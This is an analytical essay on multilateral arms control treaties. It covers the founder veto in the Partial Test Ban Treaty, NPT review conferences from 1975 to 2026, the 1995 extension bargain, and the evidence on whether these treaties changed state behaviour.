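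Ali Alatas of Indonesia chaired the conference, which met at the United Nations in New York. The sponsors had attached a draft protocol on verification, an issue the negotiators of the early 1960s had been unable to resolve. The Soviet Union supported a comprehensive ban by this time, but the British and Americans made clear that they would block any amendment on underground tests.

The sponsors therefore did not press the amendment to a vote. According to a British minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1991), they instead proposed a decision that acknowledged the subject's complexity and asked Alatas to consult governments about resuming the conference at a suitable time. The decision passed by 74 votes to 2, with 19 abstentions. Britain and the United States voted against it, and most of those abstaining were NATO members.

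The vote concerned only the conference's own future work, so it changed nothing in law and no founder could veto it. The treaty had 119 parties in January 1990, so the 74 votes exceeded the 60 needed for a majority. Some of the 74 may have been more willing to keep talking than to vote for the amendment itself, but even 117 votes for the amendment would have failed with two founders opposed.

That December the General Assembly passed a resolution on the amendment by 110 votes to 2, with 35 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Amendment of the Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, 1991). This had no effect on the treaty either. According to the General Assembly's record of a committee debate in the same session, Britain's delegate said the country needed some underground tests to keep its weapons "safe, effective and up to date".

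States negotiated a comprehensive ban as a separate treaty instead of amending the existing one. Between October 1991 and October 1992 the Soviet Union, France and the United States each suspended testing, the last because Congress forced a moratorium on President George H. W. Bush. UNIDIR's history credits the negotiations that followed mainly to these pauses, though it also calls the amendment conference a useful lever for Alatas and his allies. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. It cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it, so any one of them can delay it. Several have not ratified, including the United States and China, and in 2025 governments held another conference on bringing the treaty into force (CTBTO, 2025).

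### Is the veto the price of great-power membership?

Defenders of the founding veto argue that no great power would join a treaty that others could rewrite. Soviet behaviour around 1960 supports them. In the early test ban talks, Moscow insisted that the proposed control commission decide unanimously. In 1961 it demanded that the control organisation have three heads, one communist, one Western and one neutral, each with a veto. Mayhew found in the records of the IAEA's board that Soviet delegates complained the same year about the "automatic voting majority" of the Western powers and their allies. A government with these fears would hardly have accepted a treaty that a majority could amend over its objections. Thirty years later the majority had shifted, and the two Western founders needed the veto.

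But the argument for a veto only really fits the test ban, where an amendment binds every party. The United States and the Soviet Union did without a veto in the outer space treaty because no amendment to it could bind them without their consent. Article 40 of the Vienna Convention makes this the default rule.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has both protections, but the veto is harder to justify there because it stops the other parties from adopting a change even among themselves. The practical case for it is that two versions of the treaty would be awkward to run, and new disarmament terms would be pointless if the nuclear-weapon states ignored them. Neither reason explains why Togo should have a veto in one year and not in another.

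Critics object that the veto keeps the original terms in place even when many parties want to change them. By 1991 many parties to the test ban treaty wanted to turn its aim of ending all tests into a rule, but they could not override the veto. Similarly, India could join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a nuclear-weapon state only if the treaty's 1967 cut-off date were amended. China could block that amendment, as could Pakistan's friends on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

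The critics are right about the effect, but the veto is only part of the cause. If the test ban had allowed a majority to outlaw underground explosions, Britain and the United States could still have withdrawn and kept testing. The veto let them keep testing without withdrawing, which would have been embarrassing and might have ended the ban on atmospheric tests.

The parties have not amended the treaties that lack a veto either. In 1996 Iran proposed adding an explicit ban on use to the Biological Weapons Convention. No state could have blocked the amendment alone, but it needed acceptance by a majority of the parties and never came close. Governments have little reason to spend parliamentary time on an amendment that few people are demanding. The time needed for acceptance can vary widely, even under one treaty. An October 1961 amendment to the IAEA's statute, which gave Africa, the Middle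 East and Latin America more seats on the board, took effect in sixteen months, while the 1999 amendment is still not in force after 27 years.

Without the veto, joining states could have made a great power choose publicly between accepting a new rule and leaving the treaty, but they probably could not have changed what it did.

### Changing a treaty without amending it

Parties have mostly adapted these treaties without amending the text. The clearest case is the inspection rules under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, many governments wanted the IAEA to look beyond declared material. This required no amendment, because Article III leaves the details of safeguards to agreements with the agency. In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model "additional protocol", which requires a state to provide more information and admit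 inspectors to more places. About 140 states have one in force.

Each state can refuse an additional protocol. Brazil and Egypt have not accepted one, and Iran applied one on and off without ratifying it, then stopped in 2021. An amendment would have had the same weakness, since it too would have bound only the states that ratified it.

Governments supplemented the 1967 Outer Space Treaty with further treaties. Agreements on rescuing astronauts (1968), damage from space objects (1972) and registering those objects (1975) filled in rules that the 1967 treaty had stated only in outline. The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further and declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but fewer than twenty states belong to it, and none of the leading space powers does. A supplementary treaty, like an amendment, needs willing parties, and the biological weapons protocol failed in 2001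 for lack of them.

Parties can also agree on what a treaty's existing words mean. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take such later agreements into account. In 1996 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed that it bans the use of biological weapons. This gave Iran much of what it wanted from its proposed amendment, and no state had to ratify anything. Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Mexico proposed, deals with peaceful nuclear explosions. It is still in the treaty, but nobody expects to use it, because in 2000 the parties agreed to read it in the light of the comprehensive test ban, which prohibits such explosions.

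Interpretation works best where the wording is loose. No reading of "prior to 1 January 1967" can include India's test of 1974.

A drafting power can also promote its own interpretation among friendly governments. The outer space treaty forbids any state to claim the Moon but does not mention mining it. In 2020 the United States launched the Artemis Accords with seven other countries. These non-binding principles affirm that extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory. More than fifty governments have signed them, but Russia and China have not.

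## What can review conferences give states that did not draft the treaty?

Review conferences give joining states a regular hearing but only occasional influence. Joining states have used the Non-Proliferation Treaty's eleven conferences to press for disarmament, but the nuclear-weapon states have mostly kept the promises that suited them. The joining states had the most bargaining power in 1995, when the treaty's 25-year term was ending and the drafting powers needed their agreement to extend it. The last three conferences, including the one in 2026, ended without an agreed document.

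### How a review works

Article VIII of the treaty provided for one review conference after five years and, at Sweden's request, for further conferences if a majority of the parties asked. The parties meet to check that the aims of the preamble and the provisions of the treaty "are being realised", so they can discuss almost anything connected with the treaty. A conference lasts about four weeks. Three main committees divide up the subjects, and the conference president tries to turn their work into a final document.

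The rules allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance if consensus fails, but the parties have never adopted a final document that way, and outvoting a nuclear-weapon state would not make it disarm. In practice, any party can block a final document by objecting to it.

Since 1997 a preparatory committee of the parties has normally met for ten working days in each of the three years before a conference. It is supposed to make recommendations on substance as well as settle procedure, but it rarely makes any. The 2025 session ended without recommendations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations*.

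When the parties agree in a final document on what an article means, that agreement counts in later interpretations of the article. The document does not amend the treaty, however, and most of it consists of political promises. A government that breaks one of these promises may face criticism at the next conference, but it has not necessarily broken the treaty.

### The record since 1975

| Year | Final document? | What helped or prevented agreement |
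|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | A forceful Swedish president, Inga Thorsson |
| 1980 | No | Disarmament, especially a comprehensive test ban |
| 1985 | Yes | Wording that recorded both views on a test ban |
| 1990 | No | A comprehensive test ban |
| 1995 | No | Disarmament, though the parties agreed to extend the treaty |
| 2000 | Yes | A private deal on disarmament steps |
| 2005 | No | American reluctance to reaffirm the promises of 2000, and disputes over Iran and the Middle East |
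| 2010 | Yes | An action plan and a promised conference on the Middle East |
| 2015 | No | The Middle East conference, which had not taken place |
| 2022 | No | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant |
| 2026 | No | Iran's nuclear programme, among other disputes |

Only four of the eleven NPT review conferences agreed on a review of the treaty. The reasons for failure have changed. Until 1990, the main dispute was between the nuclear-weapon states and all the other states. In 1990, Mexico insisted on a firmer commitment to a comprehensive test ban, the United States refused, and the conference ended without an agreement. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the three latest conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue.

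The superpowers could help when they wanted to. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), they put their differences aside and worked for consensus in 1985, even though their arsenals were close to their Cold War peak.

### The bargain of 1995

By April 1995 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had 178 parties, and 90 of them had to approve an extension. The parties could extend it indefinitely, for one fixed period, or for a series of fixed periods. The Western powers and Russia had campaigned for an indefinite extension. Indonesia and several other non-aligned states proposed renewable periods of 25 years.

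In the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), Malaysia's delegate argued that renewable periods would keep the treaty in force while giving the parties a legal basis for examining the nuclear-weapon states' record. He had reason to want that basis, since by his figures the two largest arsenals held 40,000 warheads, up from 38,700 in 1970.

South Africa, which had given up its own nuclear bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) only four years earlier, found the compromise. Its diplomats had privately favoured extending the treaty for renewable periods, each requiring a positive vote. On 1 April 1995, about two weeks before the conference, Deputy President Thabo Mbeki overruled them. He wanted an indefinite extension, with a set of principles for judging how all the parties behaved. Jean du Preez, one of the two officials who drafted the principles overnight,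 describes these events in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (2026).

President Clinton had pressed Mbeki on the subject a few weeks earlier. Du Preez found no evidence that this changed Mbeki's mind, and thinks he acted because he believed freedom from nuclear annihilation was a human right. Onderco and Van Wyk (2019), in *Birth of a norm champion*, also reject American pressure as a sufficient explanation, but they could not find South African records of Mbeki's talks in Washington.

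The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, used the South African proposal as the basis for private talks among about 25 delegations. Indonesia and South Africa both insisted on linking the extension to other decisions, according to Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*. The resulting package had four parts:

- **Reviews:** Conferences would take place every five years without a majority having to ask, with longer preparation. They would set goals for the future as well as judge the past.
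- **Principles:** The parties would complete a comprehensive test ban by 1996 and start talks immediately on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons. The nuclear-weapon states would pursue "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals.
- **Extension:** The treaty would continue indefinitely.
- **Middle East:** All states in the region that had not joined the treaty should do so, and the parties would work for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction.

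Arab states acquiesced in return for the Middle East resolution. The United States and Egypt negotiated it with little input from anyone else, and the treaty's three depositaries sponsored it. The resolution did not name Israel. Jordan accepted it but said it should have clearly called on Israel to join the treaty. Syria refused to support it while Israel remained outside the treaty.

### Would the extension have passed anyway?

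The parties could not agree on how to hold a vote, so Dhanapala avoided one. According to the Acronym Institute, he got consensus that a majority supported indefinite extension. On 11 May the conference adopted the extension and the decisions on reviews and principles together, without a vote. Malaysia's delegate immediately denied that there was a consensus and said a secret ballot would have had a different result. Nigeria, Egypt and Syria also said they could not support an indefinite extension.

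How much the joining states could have demanded depends on whether the extension already had 90 votes. German diplomats counted 101 firm supporters just before the conference, and Onderco and Van Wyk conclude that it would have passed without the principles. Du Preez doubts this. Delegates from some governments that had signed Canada's list of supporters told his delegation that they had no instructions from home. Two advocacy groups surveyed the speeches and found only 63 to 73 delegations in favour.

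The extension would probably have passed in a vote. By the end, 111 states were sponsoring Canada's proposal and 14 were sponsoring Indonesia's, so more than twenty sponsors would have had to defect for it to fail. But a narrow win in a bitter vote would have damaged a treaty that relies on states' continued willingness to obey it. The joining states could therefore bargain over how united the conference would look, which won them promises but no deadlines for eliminating weapons. Malaysia complained that the nuclear-weapon states had seemed "confident of numbers" and had refused specific commitments.

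### What the parties gave up

The preamble to the 1995 decision extending the NPT indefinitely emphasises the accompanying decisions on reviews and principles, but the operative sentence has no conditions (1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference, 1995). This wording gives little support to Iran's delegate, who called the result a "conditional indefinite extension", meaning that the treaty's permanence depended on the promises made alongside it. Rauf and Johnson, in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, describe the decisions as "interlinked but not conditional", which seems right, so the treaty would still bind the other parties if the nuclear-weapon states broke their promises.

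The joining states therefore lost the one date on which the treaty needed their consent to continue. Indonesia's plan would have given them another such date around 2020. Du Preez accepts that making the treaty permanent weakened their leverage, but suspects that they might have failed to agree on extending it for another period at the 2022 conference, which the pandemic had delayed by two years.

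Threatening to let the treaty expire was also risky for non-nuclear states, because their neighbours would then be free to build bombs too. South Africa had joined partly for its own security and did not want to put that at risk. Many other governments could not have carried out the threat, although in 1995 the nuclear-weapon states were willing to make some concessions to avoid testing it.

### What happened to the promises

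At the 1995 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, China and France promised "utmost restraint" in nuclear testing. China tested a weapon on 15 May, three days after the conference closed, and France resumed testing that September. Both stopped in 1996, and the comprehensive test ban opened for signature that year, as promised.

The next large set of promises came in 2000 from a deal between the five nuclear-weapon states and the New Agenda Coalition, seven middle-sized states including Mexico, Egypt, Sweden and South Africa. A Norwegian diplomat moderated their private talks. The two groups agreed on 13 "practical steps", including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the five nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals. In 2010 the parties agreed on 22 further disarmament actions and on holding a conference about a Middle Eastern zone.

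| Promise | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a comprehensive test ban by 1996 | 1995 | Done, but it is not in force |
| Negotiate an end to producing nuclear material for weapons | 1995, 2000, 2010 | No serious negotiations |
| Keep the US–Russian treaty limiting missile defences | 2000 | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Bring the START II arms reduction treaty into force | 2000 | It never took effect |
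| Bring the New START arms reduction treaty into force | 2010 | Done in 2011; it expired in February 2026 |
| Report on disarmament by 2014 | 2010 | All five reported, mostly in general terms |
| Hold a conference on a Middle Eastern zone in 2012 | 2010 | It did not take place |

Most of the promises that the nuclear-weapon states kept were close to what they already planned to do. The United States and Russia, for example, had signed New START a month before the 2010 conference opened. But the United States abandoned the 2000 step on missile defences once a new president wanted to build them. At the 2005 conference his government would not treat the 2000 steps as binding, and delegates took more than two weeks to agree on their agenda and timetable.

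The test ban deadline is better evidence of the joining states' influence. The major powers were already negotiating a ban, but a public deadline made it harder for them to let the talks continue without agreement.

In 2015 the Arab states wanted a firm date for the Middle East conference. The draft called for the UN Secretary-General to convene it by March 2016. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected this because Israel had not agreed to the terms. The General Assembly has held yearly conferences on the zone since 2019, but Israel and the United States do not attend.

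In August 2022 Russia alone blocked the draft final document of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. Russia objected to references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which its troops had occupied since March.

### The 2026 conference

The eleventh review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, during the conflict with Iran. On the opening day the United States objected at length to Iran's nomination as one of the conference's largely ceremonial vice-presidents. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that diplomats from 130 states took part.

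The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft early to leave more time for bargaining. That draft was 13 pages long, and the fifth and last was eight. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was removed, including the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START, criticism of expanding arsenals, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not mean keeping the weapons indefinitely.

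According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments, though they disagreed about nearly everything else. But when the United States tried to delete the draft's support for the comprehensive test ban, most of the conference resisted successfully, and the last draft still included a statement that the nuclear-weapon states needed to ratify the ban.

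Joining states also lost most of a proposed new way to question the five nuclear-weapon states. Elbahtimy explains in *One Day To Go* that an earlier draft would have required each of the five to face a session on its national report at every review conference, with UN officials collecting questions beforehand. The last version limited these sessions to the next review cycle and moved them to a "private plenary", which probably excluded campaigners and international organisations. It also no longer required an interactive discussion, Elbahtimy (2026) adds in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*.

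One paragraph was still in brackets on the last day. It ended with the statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

Viet could have put the draft to the conference and made an opponent reject it in public. He chose not to, saying he wanted to remain neutral. He had seen that there was no consensus, so he told reporters that "No one blocked consensus". His decision spared both governments the embarrassment that is normally the main penalty for preventing agreement at a review conference.

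The United States then proposed adopting the section on improving reviews as a separate decision. Japan supported this, but China said the conference could not pick out one part of a package, and Russia also objected. Chatham House reports that Iran helped block it. The parties agreed to meet again in 2031, after preparatory sessions in 2028, 2029 and 2030. They rejected a Dutch proposal, on behalf of several mostly Western states, to hold only two preparatory sessions. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, saw the proposal as an attempt to undo part of the 1995 bargain and reduce the time available for questioning the nuclear-weapon states.

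The American delegate suggested that the conference might have been "the end of the relevancy" of the process. In June, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported that Russia's foreign ministry did not consider the lack of a document a tragedy. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the treaty's legal obligations remained in force but urged the parties to take three failures in a row "very seriously". Frustration with this process had already led many states to write the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. That treaty's first review conference ended in December 2026 with a joint declaration, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

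### The biological weapons reviews

Reviews of the Biological Weapons Convention have created more lasting arrangements, although its parties also decide by consensus. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information every year on high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease and published research. In 1991 they added vaccine factories, defence programmes and past weapons programmes to the exchange. The 2006 conference set up the Implementation Support Unit, a Geneva office whose three staff circulate the declarations and help governments carry out the convention. The 2022 conference added one more post.

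These gains were modest. Few states sent in declarations at first, only a little over half do so now, and nobody checks the declarations. The Soviet Union took part from the beginning while hiding its weapons programme, though in 1992 Russia used the new form on past programmes to admit that the weapons programme had existed.

The 1986 conference also agreed that any party could call a meeting to discuss a suspected violation. Cuba called one in 1997, accusing the United States of dropping crop pests from an aircraft, and Russia called one in 2022 over laboratories in Ukraine. Neither meeting settled the accusation, but Cuba at least got a formal answer from a state that could have vetoed its case in the Security Council.

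The information exchange was easier to agree on than nuclear disarmament because it placed the same small burden on every party. The great powers also wanted to know about other countries' laboratories. When the parties discussed inspections, which would have been a larger burden, they had no more success than the nuclear reviews.

### Influence or a hearing?

Review conferences arguably give these states influence because the nuclear-weapon states keep having to answer for their own commitments. Rauf quotes an American delegate as saying in 2026, "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty". Other delegations could reply by citing Article VI and the undertaking of 2000, and Canada, an American ally, asked the nuclear-weapon states to honour their word. But none of the five had to change its plans as a result.

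The consensus rule gives joining states less power than it seems to. They can refuse a weak document, but the treaty then continues as before, and they remain bound by the same duties while the five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons. Elbahtimy warns against taking too much comfort from the treaty's survival, because it also depends on governments continuing to accept it and put effort into it. Losing that support damages the treaty slowly, however, and no nuclear-weapon state has yet treated this as a reason to make a large concession.

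Joining states have more bargaining power when they control something the nuclear-weapon states want. Since 1997 Western governments have wanted every non-nuclear party to accept the additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Many non-aligned states have refused to let review conferences make it compulsory, arguing that they should not take on more duties while the nuclear-weapon states neglect theirs.

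## Did these treaties change what states did?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably reduced the number of countries that tried to build nuclear weapons, though researchers disagree about how much. The test ban moved American, Soviet and British nuclear tests underground but did not make them less frequent. Nobody has shown that either result depended on who drafted the text.

### Why membership proves little

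In weighing the case for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* cites President Kennedy's 1963 warning that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. But Kennedy was arguing for a test ban at the time, and his warning is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty.

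Comparing members with non-members also doesn't show whether a treaty changed what states did, because governments choose whether to join. A government that never wanted nuclear weapons can promise not to build them without changing its plans. Researchers call this the selection problem.

Comparing members with non-members can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 10 countries out of 100 want nuclear weapons and that the treaty has no effect on anyone. Of the 90 countries that don't want them, 85 join. Of the 10 that do, 2 join, and all 10 start weapons programmes. About 2 per cent of members then have a programme, compared with 62 per cent of non-members, so the treaty appears effective even though it changed nothing.

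It is hard to tell which governments the NPT has restrained, because it restrains only those that want nuclear weapons, and they have strong reasons to hide that aim. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that some governments joined with no interest in weapons. Others wanted them, joined under pressure, and then found that inspections made a programme too risky. In some states, a new leader regretted a predecessor's decision to join but feared that leaving would reveal an interest in weapons.

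Selection can also make the treaty look less effective than it is. The United States pressed hardest for the countries that worried it most to join, so some of the states most likely to build nuclear weapons became members. South Korea and Taiwan joined and continued to explore building them.

### What the statistical studies found

In their 2016 article *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most serious attempt to deal with selection. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then matched members with non-members that were similar on this estimate and on other measured characteristics.

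In the matched sample, members had a 1.14 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, about one sixth of the 6.65 per cent chance for non-members, according to CSIS. Matching accounts only for what researchers can measure, and governments hide a wish for nuclear weapons. But Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result.

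Earlier studies were less favourable to the treaty. Of 13 quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, 6 linked it to less proliferation and 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship. So few countries have sought nuclear weapons that reclassifying two or three of them can change a study's conclusion.

Jeffrey Kaplow, in *Signing Away the Bomb*, also concludes that the treaty slowed proliferation. His explanation begins with the idea that most governments will do without nuclear weapons as long as enough others do. Each has its own threshold. In Kaplow (2014), in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, the argument runs as follows:

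1. When a government joins, it estimates how many others will comply, partly from how strict the inspections look.
2. It revises the estimate as years pass quietly or as inspectors and spies catch someone cheating.
3. If the estimate falls below its threshold, it starts to consider cheating too.

Kaplow studied nuclear weapons programmes in states that belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and found that members were more likely to cheat after others had been caught. In *Compliance*, Kaplow (2022) finds the same reasoning in Japan's periodic discussions of whether to build a bomb. However, a clean record may only mean that nobody looked hard enough for cheating. Iraq's record looked clean until its secret nuclear weapons programme was discovered in 1991.

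If Kaplow is right, comparing members with non-members understates the treaty's effect, because the treaty would have influenced both groups. A country that joined willingly might have wanted a bomb if its neighbours had been building their own. Non-members also gain from their neighbours' restraint, which may have made some of them less interested in weapons.

The size of the effect may also have changed over time. *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024) used statistical models built on data from one period to predict proliferation in others, and found that the factors that drive countries to seek weapons have shifted since 1945. An average over several decades may therefore not describe any one decade well.

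### Enforcement by the superpowers

Other researchers give more of the credit to the countries that enforced the treaty. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, compare the United States and the Soviet Union to a cartel. Both had learned early that the spread of nuclear weapons disrupted their alliances. They did not have the means to coerce every country, so they needed a bargain that most would accept voluntarily, which would let them concentrate on the few that refused.

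Coe and Vaynman support their theory with records of the negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They infer from this theory that the treaty and its enforcement together reduced proliferation substantially. Unlike Fuhrmann and Lupu, they did not measure this effect by comparing similar countries.

Enforcement had large gaps. Bell and colleagues (2023) give American policy, including pressure on reluctant states and cooperation with Moscow, much of the credit for limiting proliferation. But they also list American deals to keep the Israeli, South African and Pakistani arsenals out of public view, which were meant to limit the damage after prevention had failed.

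In a 2014 article using data on countries from 1950 to 2000, Nicholas Miller argued that the threat of sanctions can deter governments from starting weapons programmes. After American laws of the late 1970s made that threat credible, governments that depended on American trade or protection mostly did not start programmes. Those that did start were isolated and had less to lose, so sanctions on them usually failed. Critics often conclude that sanctions don't work because they seldom stop a programme once it has begun, but Miller argued that this judges sanctions only by the countries least likely to respond to them.

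If Miller is right, it is harder to tell how much the treaty itself contributed, since the United States could have threatened sanctions without it. The threats also depended on American domestic politics. Reviewers in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on his later book noted how active Congress had been, and one asked whether it could remain so active despite party polarisation.

Kaplow (2015) argues that enforcers judge a suspect partly by which non-proliferation agreements it has joined. So even if joining the treaty mainly reveals what a government already wanted, it helps enforcers decide where to look.

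Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, propose judging the Non-Proliferation Treaty by whether it exposes cheating as well as whether it prevents it. Their example is North Korea, where inspectors' findings in the early 1990s led to action at the United Nations and to the 1994 deal with the United States. They are right that inspectors cannot punish anyone. But North Korea still built nuclear weapons, and one case cannot show how often exposure leads to a better outcome.

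### Treaties in general

The broadest evidence comes from Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), who pooled evaluations of treaties on many subjects, from trade to human rights and security. Hoffman told Democracy Without Borders that his team had found 224 quantitative studies. The team combined the 82 better ones in a statistical analysis. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but most others did not.

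Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* suggests, as its main qualification, that enforcement mechanisms could make treaties more effective in fields where they have worked less well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is hard to classify on this point because it requires inspections but contains no penalties. The Security Council and individual governments have imposed penalties instead.

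An average across fields can't outweigh a careful study of one treaty, and many of the pooled studies had the selection problem too. Still, the result is a good reason to be wary of assuming that a treaty works because nearly every state has joined it. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* sets out the team's plan to compare treaties by subject, enforcement and number of parties, among other things, but none of these comparisons would show whether it mattered who wrote the text.

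### Less fallout, more explosions

The test ban is easier to judge because explosions are hard to hide. Countries carried out about 460 tests above ground or under water before the treaty, and the three states that drafted it have carried out none since. France and China carried out about 70 more, the last in 1980. The average person's yearly radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at a little over 0.1 millisieverts, roughly a twentieth of the dose from natural sources, and has since fallen to around 0.005 millisieverts.

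The treaty's founders tested more often after it than before. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded about 590 nuclear devices up to the end of 1963, or about 30 a year. Between 1964 and 1992 they exploded about 1,200 more, or about 40 a year, all of them underground. If the treaty was meant to slow the development of new weapons, as the American delegate had told the Geneva talks in 1962, it did not do so.

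The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain might have moved their nuclear tests underground without the 1963 test ban treaty, since fallout was unpopular and their scientists were learning to get what they needed from underground explosions. The best evidence that the treaty mattered is that the informal testing pause that began in 1958 collapsed in 1961, while the 1963 ban survived much worse relations in the early 1980s.

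Compliance with the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was not perfect. The treaty forbids underground nuclear explosions that spread radioactive debris abroad, but in January 1965 a Soviet explosion meant to dig a reservoir threw debris into the air, and some of it reached Japan. The United States asked for an explanation and then let the matter drop.

The treaty may also have affected France, which never joined. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 over fallout from its Pacific tests, and in 1974 France announced that it would test underground from then on. By then more than a hundred states had renounced atmospheric tests, which probably made the French position harder to defend.

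According to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, the scholar Hedley Bull observed at the time that agreements like the test ban reduced the danger of war while protecting "the existing distribution of power". The test figures fit his description, since everyone got cleaner air while the founders kept developing weapons.

### Two treaties with more authors

Dozens of states negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in the 1990s. These two treaties are the closest thing to a comparison group for treaties drafted by great powers.

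| Treaty | Who negotiated the text | From opening to entry into force | States that have joined | Checks on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Three founders | 2 months | 125 | None of its own |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Two powers, with changes from others | 20 months | 191 | Inspections in non-nuclear-weapon states |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Two powers, with changes from others | 35 months | 189 | No routine inspections |
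| Chemical Weapons Convention | Conference on Disarmament | 51 months | 193 | Its own inspectorate |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Conference on Disarmament | Not in force after 30 years | 178 | Worldwide sensors; inspections once in force |

The treaties negotiated by many states took longer to take effect than those drafted by great powers, and have stronger verification. The chemical, biological and non-proliferation treaties ended up with much the same membership, but the chemical convention grew faster. It had about 180 parties within fifteen years, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty took nearly 27 years to reach 178. Involving more states in the drafting may have helped, but so may the end of the Cold War and the convention's restrictions on trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it.

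The comprehensive test ban has been delayed because all 44 listed states must ratify it, a requirement that Britain, China and Russia pressed for. If it had needed ratification by any 65 states, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, it would have been in force by the end of 2001.

States have mostly acted as the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty intended, but it is unclear how much the treaties caused this. Members of the chemical convention finished destroying their declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes, in July 2023. But Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature. Between September 1996, when the test ban opened for signature, and the end of 2025, only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons, and none of them had signed it. The five main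 nuclear powers, however, had stopped testing before it opened.

That restraint now looks less secure. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences (2023) calls Russia's withdrawal of its ratification a setback for arms control. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* reports that American officials accuse China of a secret test in 2020 and that President Donald Trump has threatened to resume American testing.

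These treaties are not clear examples of drafting without great powers either. The European Leadership Network (2024) points out that the United States dominated world politics when states wrote both of them, as two superpowers had when states wrote the earlier ones. In its view, all of the treaties reflect what the five nuclear-weapon states wanted.

### Did joint drafting make the difference?

A treaty can work for reasons unrelated to who drafted it. The same two governments led the drafting of all six Cold War treaties, so that shared method can't explain why the results differed so much. One treaty probably reduced proliferation, but the Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme after another treaty banned such weapons. The seabed treaty prohibited something nobody was doing.

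To isolate the effect of great-power drafting, researchers would need two treaties on the same weapon, from the same period, that differed mainly in who wrote them, and no such pair exists. The biological and chemical weapons conventions come closest in subject, but they were written twenty years apart, and the Soviet Union changed its position on inspections in between.

The best argument that joint drafting mattered is that it committed the superpowers to a text they would then enforce, which fits Coe and Vaynman's account. But a shared fear of proliferation could have produced both the draft and the enforcement. *Durable Institution Under Fire* offers a related explanation, that states stayed in the treaty and it was enforced because one or two powers dominated the world. On that view, the distribution of power mattered more than the drafting.

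Great powers can also enforce a treaty that many states wrote. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks. International teams removed and destroyed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But Syria kept some weapons and used them again. In 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the inquiry identifying who had carried out the attacks.

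## Is it legitimate for a few states to write rules for all?

A few states can legitimately write rules for all if the rules bind them too and other states benefit, but joint drafting is much easier to defend by its results than by its procedure. Governments have complained less about who wrote the Cold War treaties than about the Non-Proliferation Treaty's two classes of member and the lack of disarmament since. India refused to join that treaty but joined the other five.

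A rule can be legitimate because it came from a fair procedure in which those who must obey it had a say, or because its results are good enough that people ought to accept it. An elected parliament can claim the first kind of legitimacy even for a foolish law, while an unelected central bank relies largely on the second.

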